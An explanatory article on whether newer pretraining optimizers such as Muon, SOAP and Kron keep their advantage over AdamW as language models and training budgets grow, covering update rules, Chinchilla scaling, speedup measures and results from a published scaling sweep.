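# Do optimizer advantages grow with model size? Evidence from scaling sweeps over parameter counts and training budgets

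## Optimizers, model size and training budget

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates while a neural network trains. AdamW, a 2017 refinement of Adam, has been the standard choice for most of the history of large language models. Several newer optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, match AdamW's quality with less training text, at least on models small enough to train many times. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that careful comparisons so far conflict on whether this lead shrinks, holds or widens with larger models and longer runs.

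The dispute matters because large models are expensive to train. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train well, and a model with 1 trillion needs about 1.3 × 10²⁶, roughly a million times as many. So people develop optimizers on small models. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) used models with 360 and 660 million parameters in *SOAP*, and PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page lists training a model to the level of GPT-2 XL for $175 of compute among Muon's early achievements. Saving a quarter of the compute would matter little at $175 but a lot for a model like V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and which DeepSeek trained with Muon. At that size, a developer can usually afford only one full run and so can't compare two optimizers at full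 scale.

### What happens in a training step

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Most of them are *weights*, arranged in matrices that multiply the signals passing through each layer. In one 1.2-billion-parameter model discussed often below, a typical large matrix is 1,536 by 6,144 and holds about 9.4 million weights.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means the correct token's geometric mean probability was about 13.5%. Researchers compare optimizers by their loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on.

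The *gradient* has one entry per weight, and each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and repeats. That multiple is the *learning rate*, written η. Several other quantities shape the process:

- *Batch size* is the number of tokens behind each gradient estimate. The variance of the noise in that estimate falls in proportion to batch size, but with a fixed supply of tokens a bigger batch also means fewer steps.
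- *Momentum* is a running average of recent gradients. Stepping along the average smooths out noise from batch to batch.
- *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

Hyperparameters are settings that a person has to choose before training begins, and tuning them means training many models to find good values.

The learning rate also changes during the run according to a *schedule*. It usually climbs from near zero over the first thousand or so steps (the *warmup*) and then falls (the *decay*). Hoffmann and colleagues used a cosine decay that lowered the learning rate tenfold, and found that the loss is noticeably worse if the schedule is more than 25% longer than the run itself. A model halfway through a 40-billion-token run is therefore worse than a model whose schedule was planned for 20 billion tokens, because its learning rate is still high. A fair sweep over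 training budgets needs a separate run for each budget, with its own schedule.

### AdamW

Write $w_t$ for a weight at step $t$ and $g_t$ for its gradient. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight and then takes a step:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\, w_t - \frac{\eta\, m_t}{\epsilon + \sqrt{v_t}}$$

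Here $m_t$ is the momentum and $v_t$ is the average squared gradient. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long each average remembers; $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.98$, a pairing that Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, used in a tuned example, correspond to roughly the last 10 and the last 50 steps. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. (The full algorithm also corrects both averages for having started at zero.)

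Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the method adaptive. Suppose one weight has always had a gradient of 100 and another a gradient of 0.01. For both, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is 1, so both move by η. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $m_t$ stays near zero while $v_t$ doesn't, so the weight barely moves.

The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ shrinks each weight slightly at every step. This is the weight decay that the W in AdamW stands for. In plain Adam, practitioners usually added weight decay to the gradient as a penalty on large weights. The penalty was therefore also divided by $\sqrt{v_t}$, so weights with large gradients decayed less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division so that every weight shrinks at the same rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ for language models. With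 the learning rate of 0.008 in the example from Wen and colleagues, each weight loses 0.08% of its value to decay per step at the peak of the schedule, which adds up over tens of thousands of steps.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

AdamW updates each entry of a weight matrix separately. Shuffling the entries of the matrix and its gradient in the same way would leave each weight's update unchanged. But a matrix acts on its input as a whole. Any matrix $M$ has a singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, which describes this action as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes by the amounts on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ (the *singular values*), then another rotation.

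Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a momentum matrix and throws the stretches away:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top \quad \text{where } M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$$

$G_t$ is the gradient for the whole matrix, and μ is the momentum constant, which defaults to 0.95 in PyTorch's *Muon*. The product $UV^\top$ is the orthogonal matrix closest to $M_t$, where orthogonal means that it rotates without stretching. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a short series of matrix multiplications. Weight decay works as in AdamW.

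A two-by-two case shows the difference. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by 10 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.1. If it is the first gradient of a run, AdamW divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of four ones, which stretches (1, 1) by 2 and maps (1, −1) to zero. Muon sets both stretches to 1 and gets the identity matrix, so its update is equally strong in both directions. Whether this helps depends on whether the weak direction carries signal or mostly noise, which only experiments can settle.

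Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network's layers. PyTorch recommends a standard optimizer such as AdamW for the other parameters, including bias terms and the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors), and Wen and colleagues did the same in their experiments. A "Muon run" therefore uses two optimizers and may have two learning rates to tune.

Shampoo, from 2018, is older and does more bookkeeping. Ideally an optimizer might record how every weight's gradient varies together with every other's. For the 1,536-by-6,144 matrix that record would have about 89 trillion entries. Shampoo replaces it with two much smaller matrices, one for how the rows of the gradient vary together and one for the columns, which accumulate over training:

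$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_t G_t^\top, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}$$

The negative powers damp directions where gradients have been large and amplify those where they have been small. Many later versions replace the running sum with a fading average and the exponent of 1/4 with 1/2. Shampoo and Muon are closely related. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo's original formula reduces exactly to $UV^\top$ when it uses only the current gradient.

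SOAP runs Adam inside Shampoo's coordinate system. If $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ hold the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$ (the axes along which rows and columns of the gradient vary independently), then

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, Q_L\, \mathrm{Adam}\!\left(Q_L^\top M_t Q_R\right) Q_R^\top$$

SOAP rotates the momentum into those axes, rescales each entry as Adam does, and rotates the result back. If both rotations are the identity, SOAP is the same as AdamW. Vyas and colleagues count one more hyperparameter than AdamW has, the number of steps between updates of the rotations. SOAP also uses more memory than AdamW. For the example matrix, $L$ and $R$ together hold about 40 million numbers, compared with 9.4 million weights, and implementations often split large matrices into blocks to reduce this.

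*Scalar-based* optimizers (AdamW, NAdamW, and Lion) scale each weight's update on its own. NAdamW is AdamW with a momentum term that gives more weight to the newest gradient, and Lion keeps only the sign of a momentum average. *Matrix-based* optimizers (Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, and Kron) transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix by matrix multiplication. Kron learns its multiplying matrices gradually during training. For an $n$-by-$m$ matrix with $n$ the shorter side, the work per step grows as $mn$ for scalar-based optimizers and as $mn^2$ for matrix-based ones, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical post on reducing Muon's computation. Matrix-based optimizers therefore need to save enough tokens to make up for the extra work per step.

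### The Chinchilla law and the Chinchilla multiple

"Larger" can mean two things, more parameters or more training tokens, and the standard way of relating them comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the final loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can guess the next word of real text every time. $A/N^\alpha$ is the penalty for having a finite model, however well trained. $B/D^\beta$ is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. On this reading a better optimizer should act mainly on the last term, though nothing forces a fit to real runs to come out that way.

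Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the original plots and got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the size penalty and the data penalty are each about 0.36, which gives a loss near 2.53. Training the same model on eight times as many tokens lowers the data penalty to about 0.17 and leaves the size penalty unchanged.

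Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so under a fixed compute budget a bigger model must train on fewer tokens. The best split is where 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more tokens. The estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues give about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter one.

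The estimate of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up better than some of the fitting behind it. One of the three original methods implied about 70, which Besiroglu and colleagues traced to a curve-fitting routine that had stopped too early; their own fit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count is used. The Chinchilla formula itself is less secure, since a newer law in *Skaling* (2026) extrapolated across model sizes with about a third of its error on one full grid of runs. The ratio of 20 is best treated as a convention for comparing training budgets across model sizes.

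Optimizer studies describe a model's training budget by its *Chinchilla multiple*, which is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by 20. A multiple of 1× is the compute-optimal budget, and 8× is about 160 tokens per parameter. High multiples are common in practice because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one trained briefly. Wen and colleagues put the range for real models at 1× to more than 50×.

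Their largest model has about 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. It trains on about 24 billion tokens at 1× and 193 billion at 8×. With batches of half a million tokens, the 8× run takes some 370,000 optimizer steps and about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that the scaling law is named after, took around 400 times as many operations to train.

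Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam and AdamW at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. AdamW finished with the lower loss at both sizes, though it overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the schedule. They used AdamW for Chinchilla, which has fifty times as many parameters as the larger test model. Their only comparable large run was Gopher, an older model of 280 billion parameters trained with Adam on about a fifth as many tokens, so they could not separate the optimizer's effect from the other changes at that scale.

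## How a gap in loss becomes a speedup

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW by final loss. That was enough to pick one, but a 0.02 difference in loss doesn't show how much compute the better optimizer would save. Loss values are also hard to compare between experiments because they depend on the tokenizer and the held-out text. Researchers therefore convert an optimizer's lead over AdamW into the extra training AdamW would need to reach the same loss. This conversion magnifies small differences, by a factor that varies with the training budget, so a slightly mistuned run can look like a real difference between optimizers.

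### The token speedup

The *token speedup* is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach another optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used. A speedup of 1.4× means that AdamW would need 40% more tokens, or equivalently that the rival needs 29% fewer. Nobody knows in advance at which budget AdamW would draw level, so researchers estimate it from a curve. Wen and colleagues do this separately for each model size:

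1. Train the model with AdamW at several budgets, each with its own schedule.
2. Fit the final losses with $L(D) = aD^{-b} + c$, where $D$ is the training budget.
3. Train the rival on a budget $D_r$ and record its loss $L_r$.
4. Solve the fitted curve for the budget at which AdamW would reach $L_r$, which is $D_A = \left(\frac{a}{L_r - c}\right)^{1/b}$.
5. Divide $D_A$ by $D_r$.

The constant $c$ is the loss that AdamW would approach at this model size with unlimited tokens. In the Chinchilla law, it corresponds to the size penalty plus $E$. If $D$ is in Chinchilla multiples, $a$ is how far the loss is above $c$ at 1×, and $b$ sets how quickly the loss approaches $c$ as $D$ grows. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) uses the same ratio and calls it the token multiplier.

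Suppose AdamW's loss follows the invented curve $L = 0.5\,D^{-0.3} + 3.0$, where $D$ is the training budget. At 1×, AdamW's loss is 3.5. If a rival optimizer reaches 3.48, AdamW would need $D^{-0.3} = 0.96$, or $D = 1.15$, to match it, so the speedup is 1.15×. At 8×, AdamW's loss is 3.268. If the rival is again 0.02 lower, at 3.248, AdamW would need a budget of 10.4× to match it, so the speedup is 10.4/8 = 1.30×. The same 0.02 lead in loss is a 15% speedup at 1× and a 30% speedup at 8×.

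The reason is easier to see with the lead written as $\Delta$:

$$\text{speedup} = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{aD^{-b}}\right)^{-1/b}$$

The speedup depends on the lead as a fraction of AdamW's remaining distance to the floor. That distance falls from 0.5 at 1× to 0.27 at 8×, so the same 0.02 lead is a larger fraction of it at 8×. AdamW's curve is also flatter there, so each further 0.01 of loss takes more tokens. Conversely, an optimizer with a constant 1.3× speedup on this curve would lead by 0.038 at 1× and by only 0.020 at 8×, so a plot of losses would show its advantage nearly halving even though its speedup hadn't changed.

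Measured losses show the same pattern more strongly. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues got AdamW losses of 2.905, 2.836, 2.787 and 2.752 at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8× the training budget. These lie within 0.0005 of the curve $L = 0.24\,D^{-0.49} + 2.665$, where $D$ is the budget multiple. Muon's loss at 8× was 2.748. On this curve AdamW would reach that loss at about 8.7×, which gives Muon a speedup of 8.7/8, or 1.09×, in line with the 1.1× that they report. The best-known figure for a shrinking advantage therefore rests, at the 8× budget, on a loss difference of 0.004. At 1× Muon's lead was 0.019, almost five times as large, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.18×.

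### The compute multiplier

The token speedup holds model size fixed, but a developer with more compute would often train a larger model, and might close the gap in loss with fewer arithmetic operations that way. The *compute multiplier* is the same ratio counted in arithmetic operations, with the model size allowed to vary for the AdamW run.

Qiu and colleagues trained AdamW models at four sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and plotted loss against compute on log-log axes. They joined neighboring points with straight lines and read off the compute at which AdamW would match the other optimizer's loss. Dividing this by the compute the other optimizer used gives the compute multiplier. The match usually falls between two of the four sizes, so the AdamW compute is an interpolated estimate. If the other optimizer reaches a lower loss than the largest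 AdamW model, they extend the line through the nearest two points. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the compute multiplier equals the token speedup, as Everett and Qiu note.

A smooth version of this curve is the power law $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. It gives

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \left(\frac{L_r}{L_A}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where $L_A$ is AdamW's loss with the same compute as the rival. For language models α is small, around 0.05, so the exponent $-1/\alpha$ is about −20. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss then corresponds to about 40% in compute. That is the first-order estimate, 0.02/0.05. The exact figure is $0.98^{-20}$, or 1.50×. Their own smallest model is a good check. After tuning, AdamW reached a loss of 3.236 and Muon 3.178, a lead of 1.8%, which the formula converts to 1.44×. They report speedups near 1.4×.

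The exponent depends on whether the fit includes a floor. For the AdamW runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a power law has an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99. At a loss of 3, a 2% lead gives a speedup of 1.58× on the first fit and 1.59× on the second, as long as each exponent is used with its own floor. Putting 0.065 into the formula without a floor would give 1.36×.

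Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, set the loss floor to zero and found exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and their own variant of Muon. When two optimizers have the same exponent, the compute multiplier between them is the same at every loss, so the choice of loss matters little here. At a loss of 2.635, they got a multiplier of 1.55× for Muon on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

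### What small errors are worth

Errors in the loss are magnified in the same way. The table converts three gaps in loss into token speedups, first on the invented curve and then on the curve through the four AdamW losses of the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

| Gap in loss | Invented curve, 1× | Invented curve, 8× | 1.2B AdamW curve, 1× | 1.2B AdamW curve, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.02× | 1.04× | 1.03× | 1.07× |
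| 0.0064 | 1.04× | 1.08× | 1.06× | 1.17× |
| 0.02 | 1.15× | 1.30× | 1.19× | 1.71× |

The first two gaps are tolerances that Wen and colleagues used in their hyperparameter search. They changed one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then treated every configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss as good enough when deciding which settings to retune at other sizes and budgets. Both tolerances are sensible ways to limit the search, but a leftover error of 0.0064 at 8× corresponds to a speedup of 1.08× on the invented curve and 1.17× on the real one, and the disputed speedup is 1.1×. An error in AdamW's loss inflates the rival's speedup, while an error in the rival's loss hides some of it.

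They checked their large-model settings once, with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 1×. The search improved the loss by at most 0.003 over the settings they had predicted from smaller models. That is reassuring at 1×, where 0.003 is worth a 1.03× speedup. At 8×, they did one run each with AdamW and Muon at this size, and the same 0.003 would be worth a 1.07× speedup.

Individual settings can matter more than this. In the 1× search, doubling AdamW's learning rate raised its loss from 2.905 to 2.916, about the same increase as losing a 1.1× speedup. Halving its weight decay had the same effect. At 4×, AdamW reached a loss of 2.787, while Muon reached 2.780 with a learning rate of 0.004 and 2.793 with 0.008. Muon's token speedup over AdamW is therefore 1.12× at the lower learning rate and 0.90× at the higher one.

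The comparison therefore needs a *tuned baseline*, meaning AdamW with its hyperparameters searched as carefully as the rival's. The measured speedup depends on how AdamW was set up. Several optimizer papers had used a recipe from GPT-3 for their AdamW baselines at around 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW nearly 2× faster, and many of those papers had claimed speedups of 2×.

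Qiu and colleagues estimate that runs with identical hyperparameters differ by about 0.1% in final loss, so even perfect tuning would leave some noise. With α at 0.05, that difference equals a speedup of only 1.02×. But if the runs of Wen and colleagues vary as much, the noise for the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 8× is about 0.0028 in loss, or 1.07× in tokens. Muon's lead there is about 0.15%. A single comparison this close can't show that the speedup is 1.1× rather than 1.0× or 1.2×. A trend that holds across a dozen sizes and budgets is much better evidence, as long as the tuning errors don't grow with model size.

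Error bars on published speedups usually cover only part of this uncertainty. Hägele and colleagues report a speedup of 1.55× with an interval of 1.49× to 1.63×, which they got by resampling the points on their loss-compute curves 500 times and refitting the power law each time. The interval describes how much the speedup depends on which runs went into the fit. Its width corresponds to less than half a percent of loss, and it wouldn't widen if the AdamW learning rate were slightly wrong in every run.

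### When the rival's loss is below AdamW's floor

The formula for $D_A$ divides by $L_r - c$, so it works only if the rival's loss is above AdamW's fitted floor. On the invented curve, where the floor is 3.0, AdamW would need to train for about 460,000 Chinchilla multiples to match a rival's loss of 3.01. To match a loss of 3.0 it would need infinite training, and for a loss of 2.99 the token speedup is undefined because no amount of training takes the curve below 3.0.

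It would be tempting to conclude that the rival can reach a loss that AdamW never could. But nobody has measured the floor. It comes out of the fit, and a different fit can give quite a different floor. Wen and colleagues also fitted a single law to all their AdamW runs, across model sizes:

$$L(N, D) = 21.4\,N^{-0.1555} + 276.4\,D^{-0.2804} + 1.732$$

Here $D$ is in tokens. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, with $D$ converted to Chinchilla multiples, this becomes roughly $L = 0.34\,D^{-0.28} + 2.56$. This curve misses the four measured losses by up to about 0.005, ten times as much as the curve with a floor of 2.665, but it also had to fit the smaller models. The two curves still give similar speedups for Muon's 0.004 lead in loss at 8× (1.08× and 1.09×). They differ much more at lower losses. If a future optimizer reached 2.65, AdamW would need about 120 Chinchilla multiples to match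 it on the first curve, but could never match it on the second because 2.65 is below that curve's floor.

Wen and colleagues also trained their 130-million-parameter model with AdamW to 16×, which tests how well such curves extrapolate. A curve fitted to the losses at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8× matches them to within 0.001, but it predicts a loss of 3.219 at 16×, where the actual loss was 3.207. Measured against that curve, AdamW at 16× appears to have a 1.26× speedup over itself. For the 300-million-parameter model, the figure is about 1.13×. A curve with three constants will usually fit four points closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict the loss at the next doubling.

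Most speedups require less extrapolation than a doubling of the budget, but some extrapolation is unavoidable. If a rival leads at the largest budget in a sweep, its loss is below anything AdamW achieved, so calculating its speedup there always requires extending AdamW's curve. Everett and Qiu mark these regions with dotted lines in their plots, so the reader can see which speedups are based on actual AdamW runs. The simple power law for compute has no loss floor, so the speedup is never undefined, but this assumes that AdamW could reach any loss with enough compute. Under the Chinchilla law, loss can't fall below the constant $E$.

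### What a speedup leaves out

Neither measure includes the optimizer's own computation. Wen and colleagues count tokens because, in earlier work, good implementations kept the extra time per step under 10%. Qiu and colleagues count the operations that compute the loss and its gradient, but not those that turn the gradient into an update. An overhead of 10% would reduce a 1.4× speedup to about 1.27× and eliminate a 1.1× speedup.

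The overhead can also be much larger than 10%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares paired AdamW and Muon runs that start from the same weights. Muon won every primary comparison on equal data, but AdamW led on language models when the two had equal training time. The reference version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on its own updates. Each step therefore took over twice as long as computing the gradient alone, which a token speedup of 1.4× can't offset. Neither measure includes memory, so SOAP's extra storage doesn't change its speedup.

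## Sweeps over model size and training budget

A speedup is measured at one model size and one training budget. For example, Muon's 1.09× speedup over AdamW comes from a 1.2-billion-parameter model at an 8× budget, and we can't tell from that result alone whether the lead is so small because of the model's size or the length of the run. To separate the two effects, researchers train a grid of models with different sizes and budgets.

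### What each axis isolates

In a sweep over model size, the experimenter trains several sizes at the same Chinchilla multiple. Every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, so one with nine times the parameters trains on nine times as many tokens. This is roughly how a developer with a growing compute budget scales up. In a sweep over training budget, the experimenter keeps the model the same and changes only the number of tokens, as a developer might when training a small model for longer because it is cheap to run.

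The grid also allows comparisons at a fixed number of tokens. A 300-million-parameter model at 4× and a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 1× both train on about 24 billion tokens. If speedups depended only on tokens, these two models would have the same speedup, even though speedups would change with model size at a fixed multiple.

Each budget needs its own complete run and schedule, so testing one optimizer on one model size at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8× takes 15 times the compute of the 1× run. On a grid from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the largest model at 8× uses about two fifths of the total compute. Experimenters can tune carefully on small models with short budgets, but they usually get one or two attempts on large models with long budgets, the setting closest to real models.

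Data repetition can also distort comparisons across model sizes. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, larger models need more text, and a small dataset would have to repeat. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, held both repetition and tokens per parameter fixed across mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. Xin compared two versions of Muon with different weight decay rules, not Muon with AdamW. When both versions used the same learning rate and weight decay, the newer one saved 1.52× in compute. After Xin tuned each version separately, the saving fell to 1.03×, and this small saving grew with model size. Poor tuning therefore accounted for about 90% of the original gain.

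### The grid of Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues released the central study in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They trained models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. All four models have 32 layers, and the larger ones are wider, with widths of 512, 768, 1,024 and 1,536. Width is the length of the vector that carries each token through the network. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so tripling the width gives about nine times as many parameters.

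The training data contains about 4.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, so even the longest run (193 billion tokens) didn't need to repeat any. The loss is measured on the English part of C4, a separate collection of web text.

They tested eleven optimizers. Besides AdamW, the scalar-based ones are:

- NAdamW and Lion
- Mars, which corrects each gradient using its change since the previous step
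- Cautious, which skips any entry of the update that points against the current gradient
- Adam-mini, which saves memory by keeping one average squared gradient per block of weights
- Sophia, which divides by an estimate of the loss's curvature

The matrix-based optimizers are Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion. Scion updates the matrices inside the layers as Muon does, but updates the embeddings using only the sign of the momentum.

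Ten of the eleven optimizers ran at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8× training budgets on the three smaller models, and Sophia ran on part of that grid. Only AdamW, NAdamW, Muon and SOAP ran on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and these four also ran at 16× on the two smallest models. Wen and colleagues searched each optimizer's hyperparameters separately on the smaller models. For the largest model, they set most hyperparameters with a rule fitted to the smaller runs.

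### Larger models

The best speedup was about 1.4× at 130 million parameters, about 1.3× at the two middle sizes and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. The table gives Muon's lead over AdamW in the published losses and, in brackets, the equivalent token speedup, estimated from a curve fitted to AdamW's four losses at each model size.

| Parameters | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 0.065 (1.41×) | 0.040 (1.33×) | 0.026 (1.32×) | 0.022 (1.38×) |
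| 300M | 0.040 (1.29×) | 0.023 (1.22×) | 0.015 (1.20×) | 0.011 (1.20×) |
| 520M | 0.037 (1.31×) | 0.021 (1.22×) | 0.013 (1.20×) | 0.013 (1.27×) |
| 1.2B | 0.019 (1.18×) | 0.009 (1.12×) | 0.007 (1.12×) | 0.004 (1.09×) |

At every budget, the speedup falls by 0.2 to 0.3 between the smallest model and the largest. Between 300 and 520 million parameters it doesn't fall at any budget, so the decline comes from one drop at the bottom of the size range and another at the top.

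Tuning also changed at the largest model size, 1.2 billion parameters. At 1×, AdamW had a full search of 20 configurations there, while Muon had two runs. This favors AdamW, but the search gained only about 1.03×, which is smaller than the drop in Muon's speedup from 1.31× to 1.18×. The 8× cell is weaker evidence because its gap is close to run-to-run noise. Still, Muon beat AdamW in all 16 cells and in both comparisons at 16×, so its lead at 1.2 billion parameters is very likely real.

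The speedups can be checked without a fitted curve using HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday passages continue. At 8×, Muon's models scored 1.6 percentage points above AdamW's at 130 million parameters, 0.8 at 300 million, 0.9 at 520 million and 0.1 at 1.2 billion. These scores come from the same runs as the speedups, so the check isn't independent, but they follow the same pattern, including the flat stretch in the middle.

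At 1.2 billion parameters and the longest training budget (8×), Muon and SOAP also no longer clearly beat NAdamW, which adds almost no work to an AdamW step. The losses there were 2.752 for AdamW, 2.749 for NAdamW, 2.749 for SOAP and 2.748 for Muon. Muon was still well ahead at 1×, where it led NAdamW by 0.016, but its lead shrank to 0.006 at 2× and 0.005 at 4×.

At this size, SOAP's loss at 1× was 2.940, 0.035 higher than AdamW's. For the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, Wen and colleagues stored SOAP's momentum in a lower-precision number format and split its matrices into blocks to save memory. They note that both changes may have reduced performance somewhat, so part of SOAP's decline with size may come from the implementation.

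At 1.2 billion parameters and 8×, the newer optimizers show no gain on standard language model benchmarks. Averaged over ten benchmarks, AdamW scored 67.15, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW 66.70. These differences are also too small to show that AdamW is better. Scores on COPA, one of the ten, come in whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions, so a single COPA question moves the average by 0.1. AdamW got one more COPA question right than Muon, which accounts for more than half of the gap between them. A loss difference of 0.004 is too small to show up in these benchmarks.

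The lead over AdamW shrank with model size for Muon, SOAP and their relatives, but not for every optimizer. Sophia tended to trail AdamW in the smaller settings and slightly outperformed it when either the model or the budget increased. NAdamW, Mars and Cautious stayed within about 1.1× of AdamW after tuning, according to Wen and colleagues' 2025 slides on the study. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, who used much smaller batches, ranked Mars above Muon. If the lead kept shrinking according to a law that Wen and colleagues fitted to their runs, Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

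### Longer runs

Wen and colleagues report the opposite trend for training budget. In models of up to 520 million parameters, the speedups of Muon, SOAP and Kron grow with the number of training tokens. The researchers found no earlier work reporting this, since most optimizer studies used a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

In every row of the table above, Muon's loss advantage over AdamW shrinks as the training budget grows. At 130 million parameters, it falls from 0.065 at 1× to 0.022 at 8×, but the speedup barely changes because AdamW's loss curve is flatter at 8×.

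The published losses provide more evidence that speedups grow with training budget for SOAP and Kron than for Muon. From the 1× to the 8× budget, Kron's speedup rises from 1.21× to 1.40× at 130 million parameters, from 1.13× to 1.22× at 300 million and from 1.20× to 1.27× at 520 million. SOAP's rises from 1.24× to 1.38× at 130 million and from 1.25× to 1.29× at 520 million. Muon's speedup is highest at the 1× budget for all four model sizes.

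Much of the rise appears only at 8×, where the conversion has to extend AdamW's curve beyond its last data point. The two smallest models also have AdamW runs at 16×, which make this extrapolation unnecessary. Interpolating between AdamW's measured losses at 8× and 16× lowers Kron's speedup from 1.40× to 1.33× and Muon's from 1.38× to 1.31× at 130 million parameters, but changes almost nothing at 300 million. After this correction, Kron's speedup rises by roughly 0.1 over an eightfold increase in tokens, SOAP's rises by less, and Muon's does not rise.

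The 1.2-billion-parameter model does not follow this pattern. Muon's speedup falls from 1.18× to 1.09× as the token budget grows, and SOAP's stays between 1.06× and 1.09× from the 2× budget onward. This size also had the least tuning, so it is unclear whether the budget effect reverses in larger models.

Wen and colleagues also found that the best optimizer depends on the budget. Muon leads at 1× to 4×, SOAP and Kron overtake it at 8×, and SOAP is ahead of Muon at 16×. They conjecture that the running averages of squared gradients in SOAP and Kron, which Muon lacks, become more useful in long runs. This table shows how far Muon's loss is below SOAP's, so a negative number means SOAP did better.

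| Parameters | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 0.023 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| 300M | SOAP run failed | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 520M | 0.006 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.001 | no run |
| 1.2B | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | no run |

SOAP never leads Muon by more than 0.002, which is within run-to-run noise. Muon's lead over SOAP at 1× is much larger and clearly disappears in long runs, so there is good evidence that SOAP catches up with Muon but only weak evidence that it overtakes it. Kron's lead over Muon at 8× is at most 0.001 at any size.

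At 130 million parameters and a 16× training budget, whether NAdamW or Muon had the lower loss depends on Muon's learning rate. NAdamW's loss was 3.200, and Muon's was 3.202 with a learning rate of 0.008 and 3.192 with 0.004. Wen and colleagues write that NAdamW beat Muon, which is true only of the run at 0.008.

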